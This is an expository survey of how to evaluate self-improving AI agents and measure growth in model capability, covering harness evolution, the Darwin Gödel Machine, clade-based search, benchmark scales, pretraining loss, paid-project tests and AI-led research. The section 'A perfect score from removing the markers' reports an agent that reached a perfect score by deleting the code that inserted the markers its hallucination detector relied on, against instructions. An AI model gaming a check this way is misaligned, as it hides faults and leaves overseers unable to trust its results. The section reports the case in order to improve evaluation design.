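A system that tries many modifications also makes many attempts at the benchmark tasks, and repeated attempts raise the success rate by themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, examined this problem for agents that edit their harness, the software around a fixed language model. They compared four ways of spending a budget of five attempts per task:

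- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and selects one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each using a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution tries five versions of a harness that all tasks share, and revises it after each round.
- Harness scaling also revises the harness between attempts, but separately for each task.

These methods were tested on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three language models. The table shows the average share of tasks solved. For the first column, the agent had to judge its own work. For the second, it could see the benchmark's test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

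| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks in the first set of runs and 67.6% in the second. Harness evolution with test results solved 79.0%, which is 11.4 points above the second figure but below the 82.0% solved by simply trying five times. Individual attempts during harness evolution succeeded 69.7% of the time, so most of the 11.4-point gain came from the extra attempts.

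Wang and colleagues then evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each test task counts for about 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement, but there was no sign of a large one.

Games gave the opposite result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover, and it scores agents by how efficiently they act compared with people. With 2,000 actions per game, switching from sequential refinement to harness scaling raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a gain of about 80% for each model. On five EdgeBench games with a 12-hour limit, the score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with Terra, an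 average gain of about 11%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the solvable tasks, and the remaining failures may come from the limits of the language model. The games had unfamiliar rules, gave detailed feedback and left much more room for improvement, so agents could benefit from writing new tools, such as one that compares successive frames. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

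But the comparison had also changed. In the games, agents adapted the harness to each game separately, while the goal of harness evolution on Terminal-Bench was a single harness for every task. The game comparison also left out parallel sampling, the best method on Terminal-Bench when agents had no test results. The team didn't try the modified harnesses on new games. The results are good evidence that revising a harness can help an agent master a particular game, but they don't show that it produces a better general-purpose agent.

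Search can beat repeated sampling in machine-learning research as well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gave both methods the same number of samples on a task that involves training a small language model. They started about equal, but search did better from the second batch of 80 ideas onward, probably because it could build on earlier results.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that the best search strategy changed with the number of model calls on some tasks, and that a few lucky runs could determine the top score. An assessor should therefore compare the methods at several budgets of model calls and repeat each run.

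### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The third check is transfer to models and tasks that played no part in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a useful example because its developers tried several kinds of transfer, and because one of its agents gamed a metric. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each of the 80 rounds of a run went as follows:

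1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. Every agent in the archive has some chance of selection.
2. Have the parent examine its own test logs and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

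The archive lets a run continue from an agent that scored lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes and other changes to real Python projects.

The success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, whose tasks cover several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller, even though it includes those 50 tasks.

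Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and in the other, each new agent replaced the last, so there was no archive. Both did worse than the full system. But the full system added some features that made several attempts at a task and used a language model to select the best. Neither comparison shows how well the original agent would have done with the same number of attempts, so part of the gain may come from repeated sampling.

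| What changed | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Language model, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Benchmark, from SWE-bench to Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Benchmark, from Polyglot to SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the original tools had been limiting the model, since it scored no better with them than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved on Polyglot itself, but transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker. An agent evolved only on Python tasks performed about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

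This is good evidence that the run found some generally useful tools, such as an editor that replaces a specific piece of text instead of the whole file. But Ren and colleagues ran the same method and found that not every run produces gains that transfer.

### A perfect score from removing the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call, with invented results, instead of using the tool. The researchers detected this by having the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, with points for avoiding imitation and then for using tools in every call.

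In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by improving how it detected and removed imaginary tool calls. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then found nothing, although the model could still invent tool results.

The researchers hid the scoring functions from the agents during self-modification, and report that such gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them wasn't enough because the agent could edit the code that produced the markers. A safer detector would record tool use outside the agent's code, for example in the isolated environment where its commands run, and compare that record with the agent's text. An assessor should also read the changes behind any sudden perfect score.

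### Whether the best agents have the best descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents, on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, another self-improving coding agent. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.383 and 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the descendants' best scores.

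Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed:

clade score = total successes / (total successes + total failures).

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 28 and 26, while agent B solves 24 and its children solve 33 and 36. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its children) has passed 84 of 180 tests, compared with 93 for B's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to choose B as the next parent.

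The clade score correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. The clade score excluded the branch containing the best descendant, so that it would not include the result it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.512, not far above 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

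Some of the mismatch may come from noise rather than from a real difference between solving tasks and improving agents. A score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points when the success rate is near 50%, which weakens any correlation. A clade score averages over more tests, so it would probably predict better even if coding ability and the ability to improve agents were the same. In either case, an agent's own score poorly predicts how its descendants will perform.

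Wang and colleagues also compared the search methods using the same starting agent, language models and budget of 800 task evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, which ran into repeated errors. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system at 78.3% on these tasks, but that system used a different language model, so its score is weak evidence about which search is better.

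In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved its agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the gain was 5.3 points, from 34.8% to 40.1%. This is smaller than the 8.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but most of it seems to have carried over.

### Whether the system gets better at improving

A recursive system is supposed to improve its ability to make further improvements, as well as its ability to solve tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, separate the two by dividing an agent into a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. The system can edit both parts. To measure the meta agent M on its own, they freeze it and have it generate up to k new task agents, starting from a given task agent A:

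imp@k = S(A*) − S(A),

where S is the score on held-out test tasks and A* is the new agent with the best validation score. If one meta agent produces larger gains than another from the same starting point and with the same k, it is better at improving agents for that kind of task.

Researchers first let a system improve itself on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then gave the resulting agents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and repeated each test five times.

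| What they transferred | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had developed general methods such as recording scores and noting which changes had worked. By contrast, the researchers had adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the first two jobs, and its agents had an imp@50 of zero on the new one.

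The size of the gain is misleading, however. The starting task agents scored zero because they didn't answer in the required format, so some of the 0.630 may come from correcting the format. The improvement was much smaller when the system started with a capable human-designed grader, whose accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

There is also little evidence that the benefit keeps growing. When the system could keep editing its meta agent for 200 rounds, runs that started with transferred agents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from scratch, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The transferred meta agent apparently gave the system a head start, which the other runs largely made up. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

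*SelfSearch* (2026) found only a small benefit from having each new agent, rather than the original one, make the next modification. The average success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 points higher with a GPT model and 2.9 points higher with DeepSeek.

A stronger test would take frozen meta agents from several points in one long run and give each the same k, the same unfamiliar tasks and the same starting agent, which should already answer in the right format. If imp@k kept rising from earlier to later meta agents across repeated runs, the system would be getting better at improving agents for those tasks. If imp@k levelled off while task scores kept rising, the system would still be making progress, but its ability to improve agents for those tasks would no longer be growing.

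## Measuring growth in the capability of a whole model

The claim that a laboratory's models are becoming more capable is much broader than the claim that one change improved one agent. It covers tasks that nobody has listed and compares models that differ in size, training, tools and computing power per answer. Laboratories support such claims with combined benchmark scores, prediction loss on text, success at paid work and the share of their own research that AI leads. Each of these measures can improve for reasons other than growth in capability.

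### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it. Their statistical model assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

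C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Exam designers use a similar method, item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

The fitting takes three steps:

1. Collect published and in-house scores, and leave out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. This left 1,324 scores.
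2. Search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values.
3. Fix one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Otherwise the scale would have no definite zero or unit, since adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions.

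Researchers don't have to run every model on every test, as long as the tests have enough models in common. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.0 scores 50%. Growth at that rate would raise the score to 84%, 96% and 99% over the next three years, so someone who watched only this benchmark would think that progress had nearly stopped.

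Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, keeps a running version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, while the top score among non-reasoning models rose by 6. Small gaps mean little. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, but the 90% range for each is about six points wide.

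The scale is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. The distances depend on the assumption that scores on all benchmarks follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. If the true curves have other shapes, the ranking will mostly stay the same, but the index could rise steadily while growth in capability speeds up or slows down. The scale also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

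They also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models sped up. But when there was no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. If an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, a reported acceleration would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real one.

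In the historical data, the method detected that growth became 1.95 times as fast in the spring of 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, splits the later record by company. Capability growth roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attribute the second speed-up to coding agents that help build their successors. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The index contains only scores and dates, so an assessor would need evidence from inside Anthropic about what changed to tell which explanation is right.

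### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

According to Stanford HAI (2026), some tests that were meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, could report only that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of METR's existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

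A combined scale doesn't remove this limit. On the benchmark in the example above, the step from 99% to 99.5% corresponds to 0.23 units, or about five months of progress at the frontier. If the benchmark has 200 questions, that step is one more correct answer. A few errors in the answer key would have a larger effect. At the other extreme, hardly any model scores well on the newest benchmarks yet, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

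Contamination, meaning that test questions or answers have leaked into the training data, can directly raise a model's measured capability. If leaked answers raise a model's score on a benchmark from 70% to 90%, the formula converts that to a gain of 0.45 units, most of a year's progress. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect of a single leak, and the affected score will be higher than the model's other results predict. But Ho and colleagues found similar mismatches that probably reflect specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove there was a leak, but it is a reason to test the model on new questions. If a model has seen answers to most of the benchmarks, all its scores rise together and no mismatch appears.

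### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that uses no questions. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later learn to solve problems and follow instructions, largely through reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over text it hasn't seen.

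Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He also suggested that laboratories agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures from the article, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index:

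| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. An assessor who tracked only loss would have missed the gains made by the first generation of reasoning models.

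The loss can also fall without a useful gain, such as when a company trains on more text that resembles the test text. The loss also depends on how a company splits text into tokens, which is one reason that losses from two companies aren't comparable. Only the slopes can be compared, and only if each company keeps its test text and method fixed. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is a small sample.

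### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can do work that people have paid for. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each has a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work, which typically took 11.5 hours and cost $200 (both medians). The team keeps 230 projects private so that companies can't train on them.

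People do the judging:

1. The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the judges can open.
2. Three evaluators separately compare its work with the professional's. They have up to 20 minutes and take the viewpoint of a reasonable client.
3. Each gives a 1 if a client would reject the work, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's and a client would accept it, and a 3 if it is better.
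4. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or nearly a hundred projects. The standard error is about 3 points, so luck can't explain the rise. Because the projects are varied, private and far longer than most test questions, this is some of the best evidence that AI systems as people use them have become more capable.

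It is weaker evidence about the model alone, because the 2026 figure comes from a run at high effort and the software around the model also affects the result. In the original study, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a computer screen. To isolate the model's contribution, an assessor would have to run an old and a new model with the same tools and the same budget.

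The judging also became harder as the agents improved. Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time when almost all the work failed, but two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. When about 41% of the work passes, random verdicts would agree only about half the time, so 94% agreement would be much better evidence that the judging is reliable. The team expects agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work, and suggests using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Until someone publishes agreement figures for recent agents, some of the 41.3% that passed could be polished work whose faults take more than 20 minutes to find.

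The automation rate gives a small logo the same weight as a large architectural design. The projects Manus completed made up 2.5% of the total number but only 1.2% of the total price. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, so an agent with a perfect score might still not be able to do many remote jobs.

### The share of research that AI leads

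A laboratory whose models help to build their successors is a self-improving system, and benchmarks don't show how much of the work the models do. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, Claude is in effect judging how much of the work it led.

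If the rater wrongly credits Claude with a fixed share of the work that people led, that error can't explain the rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August, because the share would have to be below about 1% to fit February's figure. An error that grew between the two months could explain the rise. For example, if Claude wrote more of the project records in August, the records may describe its role more prominently. An assessor could check for this by having people rate a random sample of projects from both months without seeing the dates or the model's ratings.

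Even when measured accurately, the share of work that Claude leads reflects delegation as much as ability. It can go up without the model getting better if researchers come to trust the model more, if managers tell them to use it, or if Claude runs a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. The share would be more informative alongside a record of how often people had to rescue or discard the work that Claude led.

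Counts of code are easier to obtain but less informative about a model's capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported one such figure, and Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) gave a later one from a securities filing. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was also over 45 times the 2024 level. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

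The two figures are compatible. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and became 45 times as fast, the whole job would take 0.6 + 0.4/45, or about 61%, of the time it took before. The job would be only about 1.6 times as fast because the other tasks would take as long as before. The number of lines can also grow because models write longer code than people would, or code that later has to be replaced.

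Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to measuring research ability because it tests a skill that research depends on. Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But if the experimenters mainly picked points where the researcher went on to make a mistake, even a mediocre alternative would often look good.

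Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had extensive access to Anthropic and could publish their main conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

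### New ability or better use of old ability

Training can raise a score by giving a model new abilities or by making it use its existing ones more reliably. Researchers often try to tell the two apart by allowing many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

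where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving 60 of them and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%. But given nine or more attempts at each problem, the original model solves more problems than the trained one. With 100 attempts, it solves practically all of them, while the trained model still solves only 60.

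In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, was large. The team concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

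Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer, over 2,000 steps, and on more kinds of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks the base model failed however many attempts they gave it, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On mathematics problems that the base model already handled well, extra training sometimes reduced success over many attempts, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

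Lucky guesses can also make a model look more capable than it is. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if a language model judged that its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large values of k. The result depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning, but it suggests that some of the base models' apparent capability came from guessing.

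The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. A language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts nearly any model would eventually write any proof. A base model that succeeds once in a million attempts has only about a 0.03% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). If training raises its success rate to 50% per attempt, one can describe this as better use of an old ability, but within a realistic number of attempts the model can now do something it couldn't do before. An assessor should report success rates for one attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts. Success over many attempts is useful only if something, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt.

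Later evidence supports both sides. Random rewards raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math and, in a later experiment, those of an OLMo model, though they did little for several other models. So training can sometimes bring out an ability without giving the model any information about the right answers. In Kaplan's article, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with nearly the same pretraining loss, which shows how much training after pretraining can matter. But the loss figures can't show how much of that gain was already latent in the pretrained model.

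### Mathematical results

Mathematics avoids many of these problems. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so people don't have to trust a judge's impression and only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. An open problem also has no known solution that could have leaked into the training data.

Several results from 2026 pass this test. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). A model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that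 brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Plain repeated sampling is therefore an implausible explanation.

These results are strong evidence of capability growth, since earlier models couldn't produce them and people hadn't. They don't show how fast capability is growing, because a success rate requires a list of every problem the models attempted, including the failures, and each open problem can serve as a test only once. Mathematicians had also chosen these problems long before and decided that the answers would matter, so the results don't show whether a system can find a worthwhile question by itself, as an open-ended system would have to.

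The question of how much a result is worth became pressing on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) mentions the release. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether it proves a trivial identity or a major theorem. A program could produce millions of correct theorems by adding ever larger numbers, just as a coding agent can produce new code by renaming its variables.

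The quickest check on a result is whether anyone wanted the answer. An assessor can look up whether the problem had already been published, how long it had been open and how many people had worked on it. This check favours famous problems, and a problem may have stayed open for fifty years only because nobody cared about it.

Specialists can also rate the results directly. To keep reputation out of the ratings, the assessor would mix the AI's theorems with theorems from recent journals, write them all in the same style and hide where they came from. The sample should be random, because the examples a company features in an announcement are probably its best. It should also be fairly large. If specialists judged 3 out of 30 sampled results important, the share among all the results could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. Language models could rate every result, but they have the weaknesses already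 described for novelty judges.

The best evidence is what other mathematicians do with a result. Sometimes this is clear at once because much work already depended on the question. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis or its stronger version, and so lost their support. Other researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days.

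For most results, it will take years to see whether anyone uses them. Libraries of formal proofs make this easier to track because they record which theorems each proof relies on. An assessor could count the later proofs that use a result, including only those by unconnected authors, since a system could make its own theorems look important by citing them. The assessor could also measure whether adding a theorem shortens the proofs of theorems already in the library. A theorem that shortens many proofs captures a pattern that mathematicians can reuse, whereas a true but isolated statement only makes the library longer.
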